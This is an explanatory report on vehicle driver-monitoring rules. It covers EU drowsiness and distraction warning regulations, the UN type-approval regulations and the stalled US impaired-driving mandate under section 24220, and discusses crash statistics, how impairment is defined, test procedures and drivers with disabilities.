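# Rules for in-cabin driver monitoring and impaired-driver detection

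## Why cars now watch their drivers, and how vehicle rules are made

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software in a vehicle to estimate whether the driver is tired, looking away from the road or, in some newer designs, drunk. Many of these systems use a small camera that faces the driver, while others infer the driver's state only from how the car moves.

Governments have begun to write such systems into law. The European Union requires systems that warn the driver. Every new car there must have one that alerts a drowsy driver, and since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), every new car and van must also have one that alerts a distracted driver. In the United States, Congress ordered a rule in 2021 under which new cars would detect an impaired driver and then prevent or limit driving. The order is in section 24220 of that year's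 infrastructure law, a section also called the HALT Drunk Driving Act. The agency responsible, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had not proposed the rule by late October 2026.

### The deaths behind the rules

Alcohol has the firmest figures, because a laboratory can measure it. The usual measure is blood alcohol concentration (BAC), the grams of alcohol in a decilitre of blood, and almost every US state sets its legal limit for drivers at 0.08. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in US crashes where at least one driver was at or above that level, about 30 percent of all road deaths. NHTSA has since revised the 2023 count to 12,382, and its *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) puts the 2024 count at 11,904, again 30 percent.

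These deaths occurred in crashes that involved a drunk driver, and NHTSA notes that alcohol did not necessarily cause each one. It probably contributed to nearly all of them, since the agency estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94 percent of crashes with a driver at or above a BAC of 0.08. The count is also partly modeled, because NHTSA estimates the BAC of untested drivers.

In 2024, 68 percent of alcohol-related deaths occurred in crashes with a driver whose blood alcohol concentration was 0.15 or higher, nearly twice the legal limit. A detector that missed everyone between 0.08 and 0.15 could in principle still catch the drivers involved in about two thirds of the deaths. Drunk drivers made up 61 percent of the dead and their passengers 12 percent. The other 3,174 people killed were in other vehicles, on foot or on bicycles. A rule for cars would not cover all of these crashes,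 because about one in seven of the alcohol-impaired drivers in fatal crashes that year was riding a motorcycle.

Drowsiness is much harder to count. Police can test a driver for alcohol after a crash, but a drowsy driver who survives is awake by the time police question them. Police attributed only 633 US deaths in 2023 to drowsy driving. Macek (2026) puts the number at 6,326, about ten times as many, in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, a report written for the association of state highway safety offices and partly funded by General Motors.

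The larger figure is based on the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024). The Foundation started with NHTSA's in-depth crash investigations, which covered 20,292 drivers whose cars had to be towed. Investigators judged 3.1 percent of them drowsy but could not tell for 41.4 percent, or for 82.9 percent of the drivers who died. The Foundation therefore built a statistical model to estimate the missing answers from known details such as the driver's age, the time of day, the road and the type of crash, and applied it to all 208,727 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes over the five years. It estimated that 17.6 percent of fatal crashes involved a drowsy driver, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.9 to 23.4 percent, and that 29,834 people died in those crashes. Macek's figure for 2023 assumes that the share stayed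 the same.

The Foundation tested the model by hiding known answers and estimating them again, 100 times over, and the estimates missed the true share by 0.7 percentage points on average. That is a good result, but it mostly concerns drivers who survived. Investigators had established whether the driver was drowsy for only about 110 of those who died, and the model assumes that, other factors being equal, drowsiness plays the same part in fatal crashes as in crashes with severe injuries. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but police reports do undercount drowsy driving, since even the bottom of the confidence interval is about eight times the 1.5 percent of fatal crashes they attribute to it.

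In the same study, a third of the drowsy drivers in fatal crashes had also been drinking, and drowsiness was nearly twice as common among drivers at or above 0.08 as among sober ones (20 percent against 11). This overlap makes the dangers harder to rank, and adding the death tolls for alcohol and drowsiness counts some people twice.

Estimates of deaths from distracted driving depend heavily on the method. Police reports link 3,208 US deaths in 2024, 8 percent of the total, to a distracted driver, according to NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026). Some police forms have a field for distraction, while others leave it to the officer's narrative. Using studies that observe ordinary people driving, NHTSA attributed 29 percent of all crashes and 10,546 deaths in 2019 to distraction. Its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that opened the US rulemaking, attributes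 12,400 deaths in 2021 to distraction and 12,600 to alcohol. Distraction is a much smaller problem than alcohol by police reports, but the two are nearly equal by the agency's causal estimates. This is one reason the notice covers distraction and drowsiness as well as alcohol.

European figures are rougher still. About 19,400 people died on EU roads in 2025, 3 percent fewer than the year before, according to *New Publication from ERSO* (2026), a notice from FERSI, a forum of European road safety institutes. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026) links about a quarter of EU road deaths to alcohol and, "depending on country and data source", 10 to 30 percent of fatal crashes to distraction. *Fatigue* (de Goede and Stelling, 2023) repeats a Dutch institute's estimate that fatigue plays a part in 15 to 20 percent of all crashes.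 It adds that no recent international data exist on deaths from fatigue because police rarely record it.

These wide ranges reflect differences in record-keeping as much as differences in driving. Papadimitriou (2024), in *Main factors causing fatal crashes*, lists national shares for alcohol that run from about 5 percent of fatal crashes in Germany to around 30 percent of deaths in France, and warns against comparing them. Most countries rely on police reports, with no formal method for deciding what contributed to a crash. An in-depth study of 997 fatal crashes in six countries aimed to identify causes more reliably. Fatigue, including driving at the body's sleepy hours, made up roughly 5 percent of the causes it recorded. Because a crash can have several causes, this does not strictly contradict the estimate that fatigue plays a part in 15 to 20 percent of crashes, but it is a reason to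 treat that higher figure as an order of magnitude.

One reason to put the remedy inside the car is that a sensor there is present on every trip, while roadside policing reaches few impaired drivers. In random breath tests, about 98 percent of European drivers comply with the alcohol limit, but the European Commission estimates that the other 2 percent still amounts to some five million impaired drivers, and traffic police are in short supply. In the United States, drunk-driving deaths fell for decades after the 1970s and then stopped falling. They rose from 10,196 in 2019 to 13,599 in 2021, and in 2024 were still above the 2019 level.

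How a car should respond depends on what it detects. NHTSA points out that a safety system might bring a distracted or drowsy driver's attention back to the road, but it cannot make a drunk driver sober. A chime is a plausible response to a long glance at a phone. For alcohol, a rule that requires only warnings leaves the decision about whether to drive to someone whose judgement the alcohol has affected.

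### What the sensors observe

A driver-facing camera records the face and eyes. Software tracks where drivers look, how long they look away from the road, how often and how slowly their eyelids close, and whether they yawn or their head drops. From these signs it infers attention or tiredness. A camera cannot detect alcohol in the blood, so developers who want to use one to identify drunk drivers look for alcohol's effects on glances and facial features, often together with data on how the car is moving.

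A steering-input monitor needs no view of the driver. It tracks steering and lane-keeping for patterns typical of fatigue, such as a period without corrections followed by an abrupt one. It has no data until the car is moving, and it loses much of its data when an assisted driving system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, is in use.

Breath sensors measure alcohol in exhaled air. The familiar version is the ignition interlock, which courts and licensing authorities impose on people with drink-driving convictions. The driver blows into a tube, and the engine will not start until the sample is acceptable. Newer designs draw in air near the driver, and their developers want them to work without a deliberate breath. Breath sensors do not measure tiredness or attention.

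A touch sensor estimates the alcohol in a driver's tissue by shining light into the skin and measuring the light that returns. The driver puts a finger on a surface, which could be the start button. NHTSA and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a carmakers' body, have supported work on both breath and touch sensors since 2008 through a joint programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS).

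### Approval before sale, or the maker's own word

European vehicle law works by type approval. A manufacturer may not sell a new model until a national authority has examined it, usually with the help of a test laboratory, and found that it meets every rule that applies. An approval from one member state holds in all the others. This system is practical for driver monitoring because test engineers cannot make a driver tired on demand, and an approval authority can consider the manufacturer's own documents and trial results alongside its own checks.

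The European Parliament and the member states' governments pass the basic law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, fills in the technical detail through delegated regulations. The United Nations produces similar rules. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva, known as WP.29, drafts type-approval regulations, and countries that apply one of them recognise each other's approvals under it.

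EU and UN vehicle rules influence each other. In March 2026 the UN forum WP.29 took up two driver-monitoring rules that follow the EU's texts. Representatives of the countries in the type-approval agreement adopted the drowsiness rule by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026) and the distraction rule by the same margin (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). According to the decision that set the EU's position for the session, published on EUR-Lex, the UN regulations will bind the EU and influence its type-approval law.

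In the United States, NHTSA writes federal motor vehicle safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. No authority approves a car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can test cars afterwards and order recalls. The United States is not a party to the type-approval agreement, so the UN regulations do not apply there.

Self-certification makes the test especially important. By statute, a standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA takes this to mean that a manufacturer must be able to know for certain, when it certifies a car, whether the car would pass the agency's test. The agency has therefore built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's exhalation, so that engineers could test every car with the same breath. Cameras that infer drunkenness from a face would need their own test tools, which NHTSA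 has not yet developed. The need for an objective test is an obstacle to regulating a driver's state in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in Europe.

Congress can order a standard and set a deadline, as it did in section 24220, but NHTSA still has to write one that satisfies the older statute. The agency normally does so in three stages. An advance notice collects information, a proposed rule sets out draft text for comment, and a final rule binds manufacturers. The impaired-driving rule has reached the first stage. The 2024 advance notice described three options (measuring BAC, monitoring the driver for signs of impairment, or combining the two). It left out drugs other than alcohol because the agency considered the technology and test methods too immature. The notice drew more than 3,000 comments.

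Rating bodies cannot keep a car off the market, but they put pressure on manufacturers because buyers read their scores and manufacturers advertise them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US body, has announced that by 2030 the criteria for its top award will include features that address risky behaviour such as impaired driving. NHTSA runs its own rating scheme, the New Car Assessment Program, and is considering whether to list vehicles with impaired-driving technology there. Europe has a separate programme, Euro NCAP.

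The table lists the main legal instruments. For the two UN regulations, the last column gives the expected entry-into-force date, as listed in June in GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026).

| Instrument | Date | What it requires | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation | November 2019 | A list of safety systems, including both driver warnings, that new vehicles need for EU type approval | In force; phased in from July 2022, with a further phase on 7 July 2026 |
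| Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341, drowsiness warning (DDAW) | April 2021 | A system that infers tiredness from driving or steering patterns and alerts the driver | Applies to new types since 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024 |
| Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590, distraction warning (ADDW) | 2023 | A system that alerts a driver who looks away from the road too long | Applies to all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026 |
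| UN Regulation 182 | March 2026 | Type-approval rules for drowsiness warnings, modelled on the EU's | Adopted; expected entry into force 20 October 2026 |
| UN Regulation 183 | March 2026 | Type-approval rules for distraction warnings, modelled on the EU's | Adopted; expected entry into force 20 October 2026 |
| Section 24220, United States | 15 November 2021 | A federal standard for technology that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving | Original deadline of November 2024 missed; no proposed rule by late October 2026 |
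| NHTSA advance notice, United States | 5 January 2024 | Nothing of manufacturers; asks the public for information on three options | Comment period closed March 2024; no proposed rule by late October 2026 |

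## What the law means by an impaired driver

Section 24220 requires a standard for "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology". Subsection (b) gives three alternative definitions of that technology, but the section never defines "impaired". The omission matters because a qualifying system must be able to prevent or limit driving as well as detect a problem.

### Three limbs and one undefined word

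Under limb (A), a system qualifies if it can passively monitor how someone drives, "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired", and intervene "if an impairment is detected". The phrase "may be impaired" suggests a suspicion, while "an impairment is detected" suggests a finding. The limb sets no threshold, lists no causes and does not mention alcohol.

A system qualifies under limb (B) if it can passively and accurately detect whether the driver's BAC is "equal to or greater than" the concentration described in section 163(a) of title 23 of the US Code, and intervene when it detects a BAC "above the legal limit". Section 163(a) provides grants to states that make driving at 0.08 an offence in itself, with no need to prove bad driving. The phrase "above the legal limit" is less precise, because the legal limit varies with the state and the driver's age. NHTSA reads the limb as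 referring to one prescribed limit, currently 0.08.

Limb (C) combines the two, but the statute does not specify how. A car might intervene when either test is positive, or only when both are. In its 2024 advance notice, NHTSA hoped that a combination would catch more drunk drivers and reduce false alarms. These goals conflict, because accepting either signal catches more drivers, while requiring both reduces false alarms. In one design the agency suggested, a sensor that reacts to a trace of alcohol (a BAC of 0.02) would activate the performance monitor, and the decision would then rest mainly on eye movements and lane-keeping. That design might miss a driver at 0.10 who drove well, although a system based on BAC alone would stop them.

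A system can therefore satisfy the performance limb without sensing alcohol, and the BAC limb without detecting that the driver is asleep. NHTSA reads the section as allowing a final rule that doesn't let manufacturers choose between the two. If the agency did give them a choice, two new cars could both comply but respond to different kinds of impairment.

### How the regulator read the word

NHTSA acknowledged in the notice that engineers and industry have no clear and consistent definition of impairment. The agency started with a very broad definition that covers anything that diminishes a person's ability to perform driving tasks and makes a crash more likely. This includes alcohol, other drugs, drowsiness, distraction and sudden illness. Similarly broad federal rules bar commercial drivers from driving when fatigue, illness "or any other cause" makes it unsafe. Such a rule works because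 a person can apply it with judgement, but a car needs a definition based on something a sensor can measure.

The agency then narrowed the scope to alcohol, drowsiness and distraction, giving priority to alcohol. This excludes drugs and sudden illness, though the notice includes questions about how cars should respond to incapacitated drivers.

NHTSA said it put alcohol first because alcohol is associated with more deaths and has well-defined legal thresholds and measurements. The first reason is weak because the agency's own causal estimates put alcohol and distraction almost level. The second is stronger, since drowsiness has no accepted definition in driving and researchers disagree about how to measure a wandering mind. Visual distraction is easier to measure, since glances away from the road that last more than two seconds raise the risk of a crash. The agency still included drowsiness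 and distraction, partly because the same sensors might detect all three states.

It also concluded that Congress had not meant to limit the section to alcohol. The wording supports this, because the performance limb has no restriction to alcohol and the phrase "drunk and impaired" would be repetitive if the two words meant the same thing. The best evidence against it is the section's statement of purpose, "To ensure the prevention of alcohol-impaired driving fatalities", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New infrastructure law will mandate drunken driving safety protocols*. On that reading, the performance limb is another way to catch drunk drivers when nobody can measure their blood alcohol.

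Outside groups have similarly differed over which kinds of impairment to emphasize. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Driver Impairment and Privacy* describes the mandate as covering alcohol, inattention and drowsiness. In its comments on the notice, AAMVA, the association of motor vehicle administrators, focused on technology that detects "a legally intoxicated driver", the idea behind the BAC limb. A working group co-chaired by Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) asked in 2023 for the rule to cover several kinds of impairment.

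The broad reading seems the better one. The dispute is over whether Congress has ordered a rule on drowsy and distracted drivers, but NHTSA could write one either way. As the agency points out, its general powers already allow it to regulate any type of driver impairment if the standard passes the usual statutory tests. Its attention has narrowed, however. In December 2024 NHTSA was still researching tests and responses for drowsiness and distraction, but every test method it describes in its February 2026 report to Congress is for alcohol.

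### The European alternative

EU law avoids this argument because the General Safety Regulation defines drowsiness and distraction warnings separately, each by its function, without relying on a general concept of impairment. A regulator can therefore set a trigger for each warning without deciding whether a tired driver and a driver reading a text message share a condition.

Neither warning is for alcohol, but the regulation requires a standard interface that makes it easier to fit an ignition interlock later if a court or an employer insists on one for a particular driver. Misreadings also do less harm under the EU's approach. A drunk driver whose weaving sets off the drowsiness warning gets the wrong message, and a sober driver who sets it off by mistake hears an unnecessary alert. An American system that can stop the car needs a clearer definition of which drivers it should stop. The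 drawback of the European approach is that no EU rule requires a new car to recognise a drunk driver.

### Alcohol, ability, driving and crime

Four different things tend to go under the name of impairment:

- **Alcohol in the body** is a quantity, which a laboratory can measure.
- **Reduced ability** is a change in the person, compared with how they would drive sober and rested.
- **Poor driving on the day** is what the car actually does, such as drifting across a lane.
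- **A criminal offence** is a legal category whose boundary legislators set.

The BAC part of the law relies on measuring alcohol and uses the threshold from the definition of an offence. The performance part relies on inferring reduced ability from driving and from signs such as eye movements. Either inference can be wrong. For example, people with full ability sometimes drive badly, and people with reduced ability can drive well for miles on an empty road.

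Across a population, driving ability declines as blood alcohol concentration (BAC) rises. According to NHTSA, drivers typically become worse at following a moving target and at doing two things at once by about 0.02. Steering and responses to emergencies suffer by 0.05, and control of speed becomes erratic by 0.08. By 0.15, drivers have substantially less control of the vehicle. For an individual, though, the agency calls BAC an "imperfect measurement of probable impairment". Some regular drinkers learn to compensate by driving more cautiously, and some develop a tolerance, so low to moderate doses affect them less visibly.

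Police officers judge impairment from several kinds of evidence. An officer may notice the driving, the smell of alcohol and slurred speech, and may run a field sobriety test, such as walking heel to toe, before a breath test measures alcohol concentration. NHTSA asked whether a vehicle rule should use alcohol concentration alone. The regulations for driving on federal land prohibit driving at a concentration of 0.08 or above, and separately prohibit driving when alcohol or other drugs leave a person unable to do so safely.

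NHTSA uses its own terms inconsistently. In the notice, "drunk driving" meant driving at or above the legal threshold, and "alcohol-impaired driving" covered a wider set of effects that can begin below it. In its death counts, however, NHTSA uses "alcohol-impaired" only for crashes with a driver at 0.08 or higher. NHTSA has also changed its definition of a false positive. The notice defined it as a system flagging someone who is not impaired. The December 2024 report added people whose impairment "is lower than the legal limit", although the legal limit is an amount of alcohol, not a degree of impairment. Flagging a driver at 0.06 who is driving worse than usual would therefore be a false positive under the later definition but not the earlier one.

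### Drivers who test the definitions

A habitual drinker with a BAC of 0.09 might drive steadily. Under the BAC limb the car should stop them, and they are committing an offence in every state, but a system that monitors driving performance might detect no impairment. The BAC limit is better supported in this case, because steady lane-keeping on a quiet road is weak evidence that the driver could respond normally if a child ran out, and the evidence on tolerance concerns low to moderate doses.

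The BAC part of the law gives a car no reason to act when a driver weaves at 0.06, but a working system that monitors driving performance should flag them. In most states this driver is under the fixed limit, though a prosecutor might still show that alcohol had made them unsafe. Crashes in which a driver had a BAC between 0.01 and 0.07 killed 2,041 people in 2020. NHTSA worried that people who had been drinking might assume they were safe to drive because the car started.

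Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018, but the BAC limb of section 24220 still refers to the federal 0.08, so a car could comply with the standard and let its owner commit an offence there. The same could happen in every state with drivers under 21, who are prohibited from driving at 0.02 or more. Under the regulations for federal land, stricter state limits apply, but section 24220 has no such clause. NHTSA asked whether it should set a threshold below 0.08, and whether local jurisdictions or fleet owners should be able to have a car's threshold lowered. The BAC limb covers only detection at 0.08 or above, so the agency might have to rely on its general powers to set a lower national threshold.

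The BAC limb does not cover a nurse driving home after a night shift with no alcohol in their blood. Under the performance limb, the nurse is impaired on NHTSA's reading, but falls outside the section altogether if "impaired" means impaired by alcohol. Even on NHTSA's broader reading, nobody has set the point at which ordinary tiredness becomes impairment. Systems can also confuse the two conditions. In research for NHTSA at the University of Iowa, an algorithm occasionally classed drowsy drivers as drunk. NHTSA asked whether a system needs to identify the kind of impairment at all. If it does not, a tired driver who might respond to a warning and a short rest could face a restriction designed for a drunk driver.

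Formally excluding drugs from the notice may achieve little. A driver on prescribed opioids may be a patient on a stable dose, or someone who has just doubled it and is nodding off, and the BAC limb covers neither. NHTSA left drugs out partly because a positive test does not establish impairment. Some drugs stay in the body long after their effects end, and some drivers need their medication to drive safely. The limits of drug tests are also a reason for caution about MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision* (2023), which supports the mandate partly by pointing to the rising number of drivers in serious crashes who test positive for drugs other than alcohol.

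But sedating drugs make people drowsy, so a performance system that reacts to drowsiness will react to some drugged drivers even though the rule excludes them. The same goes for cannabis, whose effects on driving overlap with those of alcohol, tiredness and distraction. NHTSA accepted that systems built for other impairments might detect some drugged drivers, but because the rule excludes drugs, no manufacturer would have to prove that its system can do so.

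### Sober drivers with disabilities

A sober driver with a tremor, a facial palsy or a prosthetic eye is under every BAC limit, so in principle the BAC part of the definition protects them from being classed as impaired, but the hardware may not. For example, a touch sensor measures light returning from living skin, so it can't read a prosthetic hand.

The performance limb is riskier because software trained on typical drivers could mistake the effects of a medical condition or disability for sleepiness or drink. A palsy can leave an eyelid drooping or unable to close. A prosthetic eye does not track like the other eye, and its pupil never changes size. A tremor can add small movements to the steering. NHTSA raised similar cases when it asked which signs distinguish the effects of alcohol from conditions that sober people can have. Its examples were nystagmus, a jerking of the eyes that police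 look for in drunk drivers, and myokymia, an involuntary muscle twitch.

The word "performance" might protect drivers whose faces look unusual, because a strict reading would require evidence from the driving itself before a car could act. However, NHTSA lists pupil size, facial expression, heart rate and sweat among the measures that might serve under this part of the law, which suggests a looser reading. Comparing drivers with their own normal behaviour would be another protection. In the Iowa research, tuning the algorithms to individuals improved the detection of both alcohol and drowsiness, though NHTSA sees substantive challenges in doing this for everyone who drives.

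Disability law gives limited protection to drivers whom monitoring systems wrongly classify as impaired. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids discrimination in programmes that federal agencies run or fund. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 covers employers, state and local governments and businesses open to the public. Neither sets design rules for private cars, so a driver whose own car made this mistake would have no obvious claim against its manufacturer under these laws. But an employer whose van locked out a worker with a palsy would probably have to find an alternative unless that caused undue hardship. It is less clear whether section 504 applies to a vehicle standard itself, since a standard regulates manufacturers and provides no service to drivers.

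Vehicle safety law may matter more. NHTSA must consider whether a standard is reasonable and practicable, and it asked in its notice how systems could account for facial differences, chronic conditions and adaptive driving equipment. A final rule that ignored the answers could be challenged in court. Federal law also bars manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling equipment that a standard requires, but it does not bar owners. NHTSA exempts businesses that modify vehicles for disabled people, but only for a list of named standards. Unless the agency added the new standard to that list, a specialist who fits hand controls could not lawfully switch off a monitor that kept misreading a customer, although the customer could.

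## Drowsiness and distraction warnings under European and UN rules

Each of the two EU warnings needs a testable trigger. For drowsiness, the trigger is a level on a scale that volunteers use to rate their own sleepiness, and a compliant system can miss most drowsy episodes. For distraction, it is the number of seconds a driver spends looking down into the cabin. The distraction test is much stricter but covers only one form of inattention.

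### The drowsiness warning

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers cars, vans, buses and trucks that can go faster than 70 km/h. The warning system must switch itself on above 70 km/h, begin monitoring within five minutes, and then work normally between 65 and 130 km/h. The European Commission left out slower driving because fatigue mostly affects people on long journeys at a constant speed, and because steering in towns changes too often for the available technology to interpret. A driver who is already tired may therefore get no warning on city streets. Even at higher speeds, the system only has to be effective on multi-lane roads where lane markings are visible on both sides.

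The system must use the vehicle's behaviour, such as steering patterns typical of fatigue or a car that wanders more within its lane. Manufacturers can add other measurements, including physiological ones, to make the result more reliable.

The Commission based the warning threshold on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). The car must warn a driver at level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") or above, and may warn at level 7 ("sleepy, no effort to keep awake").

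The manufacturer tests the drowsiness warning system and gives the results to the approval authority. The test requires at least ten volunteers who had no part in developing the system. They drive in a simulator, or on a real road with a safety backup such as a second driver with dual pedals. Once they begin to feel sleepy, they rate their sleepiness about every five minutes, and each rating covers the previous five minutes. The Commission recommends muting the warning during the trial because the sound could wake the volunteer and distort the next rating.

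Engineers then compare the warnings with the ratings. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. A miss occurs when a volunteer's rating rises from below 8 to 8 or above and the system gives no warning. If the trial continues and the next rating falls back to 7, the engineers instead count the system as correct not to warn and record the case as an outlier. If the next rating is below 7, they discard the trial as unreliable. A volunteer's sensitivity score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings and misses, so one correct warning and three misses give a score of 25 percent.

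These counting rules favour the manufacturer. A warning at level 7 counts as a success, but the lack of one at that level doesn't count as a failure. Short periods at level 8 can be excluded. If the system needs time to learn a driver's habits, the manufacturer also excludes results from the learning period, up to the first 30 minutes.

The ratings are a weak point because they depend on sleepy people judging their own sleepiness. Volunteers must be trained on the scale first. Manufacturers can use other measures instead, such as brain activity, eyelid closure or video scored by at least three independent sleep experts, if they show that the results match the scale. These methods are probably better, but the rule does not require them.

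A drowsiness warning system can pass in two ways. The first requires an average sensitivity above 40 percent in a simulator or 35 percent on an open road, so a compliant system can miss almost 60 of every 100 drowsy episodes in a simulator, or almost 65 on the road. The second requires the lower bound of a 90 percent confidence interval to be above 20 percent in a simulator or 17.5 percent on an open road, with no minimum average. The Commission explains this as 95 percent of participants having a sensitivity above that level. It prefers the second test because it favors systems that work equally well for everyone, but a system that caught only 30 percent of each volunteer's drowsy episodes would pass.

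These figures are shares of episodes. The share of drowsy drivers who never get a warning is probably smaller, because a system that misses a driver's drowsiness after an hour may still detect it 20 minutes later if they are still driving.

Another problem is the small sample, since the test needs only ten volunteers with one drowsy episode each. On an open road, four correct warnings out of ten would meet the first criterion. A system that catches only 30 percent of episodes would get at least four right by luck about 35 percent of the time. In a simulator, where it would need five, the chance is about 15 percent.

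The rule has no numerical limit on false alarms. The annex defines symbols for false positives and true negatives, but the pass mark uses neither. A system that sounded every few minutes, whatever the driver's state, would score 100 percent for sensitivity. Only a general duty to "avoid or minimise the system error rate" and the test laboratory's judgement could prevent its approval. This seems a more serious gap than the low pass mark, because the Commission could defend a modest detection rate if it also knew that most of the warnings were right.

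The laboratory reviews the trial report and can look at raw data, including data the manufacturer excluded. It also runs at least one test itself, using the manufacturer's protocol. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the laboratory can repeat a failed test up to twice. This test can confirm that the warning works, but it cannot show how often a tired driver would get one.

The Commission said it had set the requirements at a "realistic and attainable" level because the technology was immature. That was a reasonable defence in 2021, but it is weaker now that every new car must also monitor where the driver is looking. Most cars will do this with a camera that could also detect closing eyelids.

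### The distraction warning

The second rule, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, covers only long visual distraction, when a driver looks in the wrong place for too long. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) explains that drivers and seating positions vary widely and that few such systems were on the market. The rule does not require a car to detect that a driver who is looking at the road is absorbed in a phone call.

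The technical details are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). They divide what the driver can see into three areas, measured from a fixed point where the driver's eyes should be, 635 millimetres above a reference point in the seat:

- **Area 1** is the roof and anything in the cabin more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead.
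- **Area 2** is the windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- **Area 3** is everything more than 30 degrees below eye level that is not already in one of the other two areas.

Only looking at Area 3 counts towards the warning, unless the manufacturer chooses to extend it. Area 3 typically covers the driver's lap, the gear lever and the lower part of the dashboard. Looking in a door mirror or over the shoulder does not start the timer, which prevents many unnecessary warnings. Reading a phone in a windscreen mount or turning round to talk to a child in the back seat does not start it either.

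The car must warn a driver whose gaze has stayed in Area 3 for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h. It must show a visual warning and add a sound, a vibration or both, and it can intensify these warnings until the driver looks up.

Consider a driver at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, who looks down to change a setting on a touchscreen in Area 3.

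| Time since the driver looked down | Distance covered | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 25 m | Nothing |
| 2 seconds | 50 m | Nothing |
| 3 seconds | 75 m | Nothing |
| 3.5 seconds | 87.5 m | The car must warn the driver |
| 4 seconds | 100 m | In an approval test, a system still silent at this point has missed the glance |
| 5 seconds | 125 m | The latest time for a warning if the manufacturer has declared conditions that make tracking difficult |

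This warning comes 3.5 seconds into a glance away from the road, 1.5 seconds after the point at which glances become riskier. If the driver needs another second to look up and take in the road, the car will have travelled more than 110 metres since they last saw the road.

The rule would also not require a warning if the driver repeatedly looked down for three seconds and up for one, even though they would spend three quarters of the time reading the screen. The manufacturer sets how brief a glance away from Area 3 the system should ignore, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds, so looking at the road for a full second would normally reset the timer. The Commission knows about this gap and plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 that could cover repeated glances, mental distraction and drivers who turn to look behind them.

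If the manufacturer mounted the screen high enough to fall within 10 degrees of the windscreen, it would be in Area 2, and the rules would not require a warning however long the driver read it. A high screen keeps the road closer to the centre of the driver's vision, but a driver reading text is still not watching traffic.

Because the limit changes at 50 km/h, a driver at 49 km/h can cover about 82 metres before the warning is due, while one at 50 km/h can cover only about 49 metres. The longer limit for slower traffic presumably reduces unnecessary warnings, but it is not obvious that it should be almost twice as long, because towns have many pedestrians.

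### How a laboratory tests the distraction warning

This rule is easier to test, because an engineer can tell the test driver where to look. The driver looks at a series of points in up to 14 zones, including each knee, the passenger footwell, the air vents, the instrument cluster and the infotainment display. The laboratory tests each point at 20 to 35 km/h and again at 50 to 65 km/h, and it may simulate the speed. Before each measurement, the system must have judged the driver attentive for at least 15 seconds. The driver then looks at the point until the warning sounds, or until at least three seconds after it should have sounded.

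The laboratory allows an extra half second for measurement error, so a system misses a warning if it has not alerted the driver within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower one. After a miss, the laboratory repeats the measurement up to twice, with the driver acting out a different distraction each time. A system that misses all three times at any test point fails the whole test.

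One correct warning in three attempts is therefore enough at each point. With all 14 zones present, a system that randomly missed one long glance in five would undergo 28 measurements and have about an 80 percent chance of passing them all. The test is much better at detecting consistent blind spots. If a camera could never see the driver's eyes during glances at the left knee, the system would miss all three attempts and the car would fail.

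As with drowsiness, the laboratory's test counts missed detections but not false alarms. The system must "minimise" false alarms under real driving conditions, but the Commission set no numerical limit. The manufacturer can also list activities that its system will not treat as distraction during the test.

### Drivers whose eyes the camera cannot follow

The test driver must wear no glasses, hat or mask and have no facial hair apart from eyebrows, unless the manufacturer agrees to a harder test. Their eyes must also be close to the expected position. A system that works poorly on drivers with beards or thick glasses could therefore pass the laboratory's test.

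For everyone else, the rules rely on the manufacturer's documents, which must describe the system's limitations, including any that relate to the driver, and provide evidence from repeated tests with people. The evidence must show that, within those limitations, the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. When a declared limitation makes the eyes harder to track, the system can take 1.5 seconds longer to warn the driver, so the limits become 5 seconds at higher speeds and 7.5 at lower ones.

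Some drivers will fall outside even those limits because the camera cannot detect enough of their face. The manufacturer must tell them, either in a dashboard message or in writing, that the system may not work properly. A driver with facial palsy or a prosthetic eye could therefore be left with no useful warnings and only a short notice in the manual. The manufacturer must also explain how the system may be tuned in a vehicle adapted for a driver with special needs, which goes beyond what the drowsiness rule requires.

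If the camera's sensor measures no light while the system is on, for example because the camera is covered, the car must display a constant failure signal.

### When the rules apply

Manufacturers could ask for approval under the distraction rule from January 2024. The rule applied to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles two years later. During those two years, dealers could sell new cars with or without the warning, depending on when the authorities had first approved the model.

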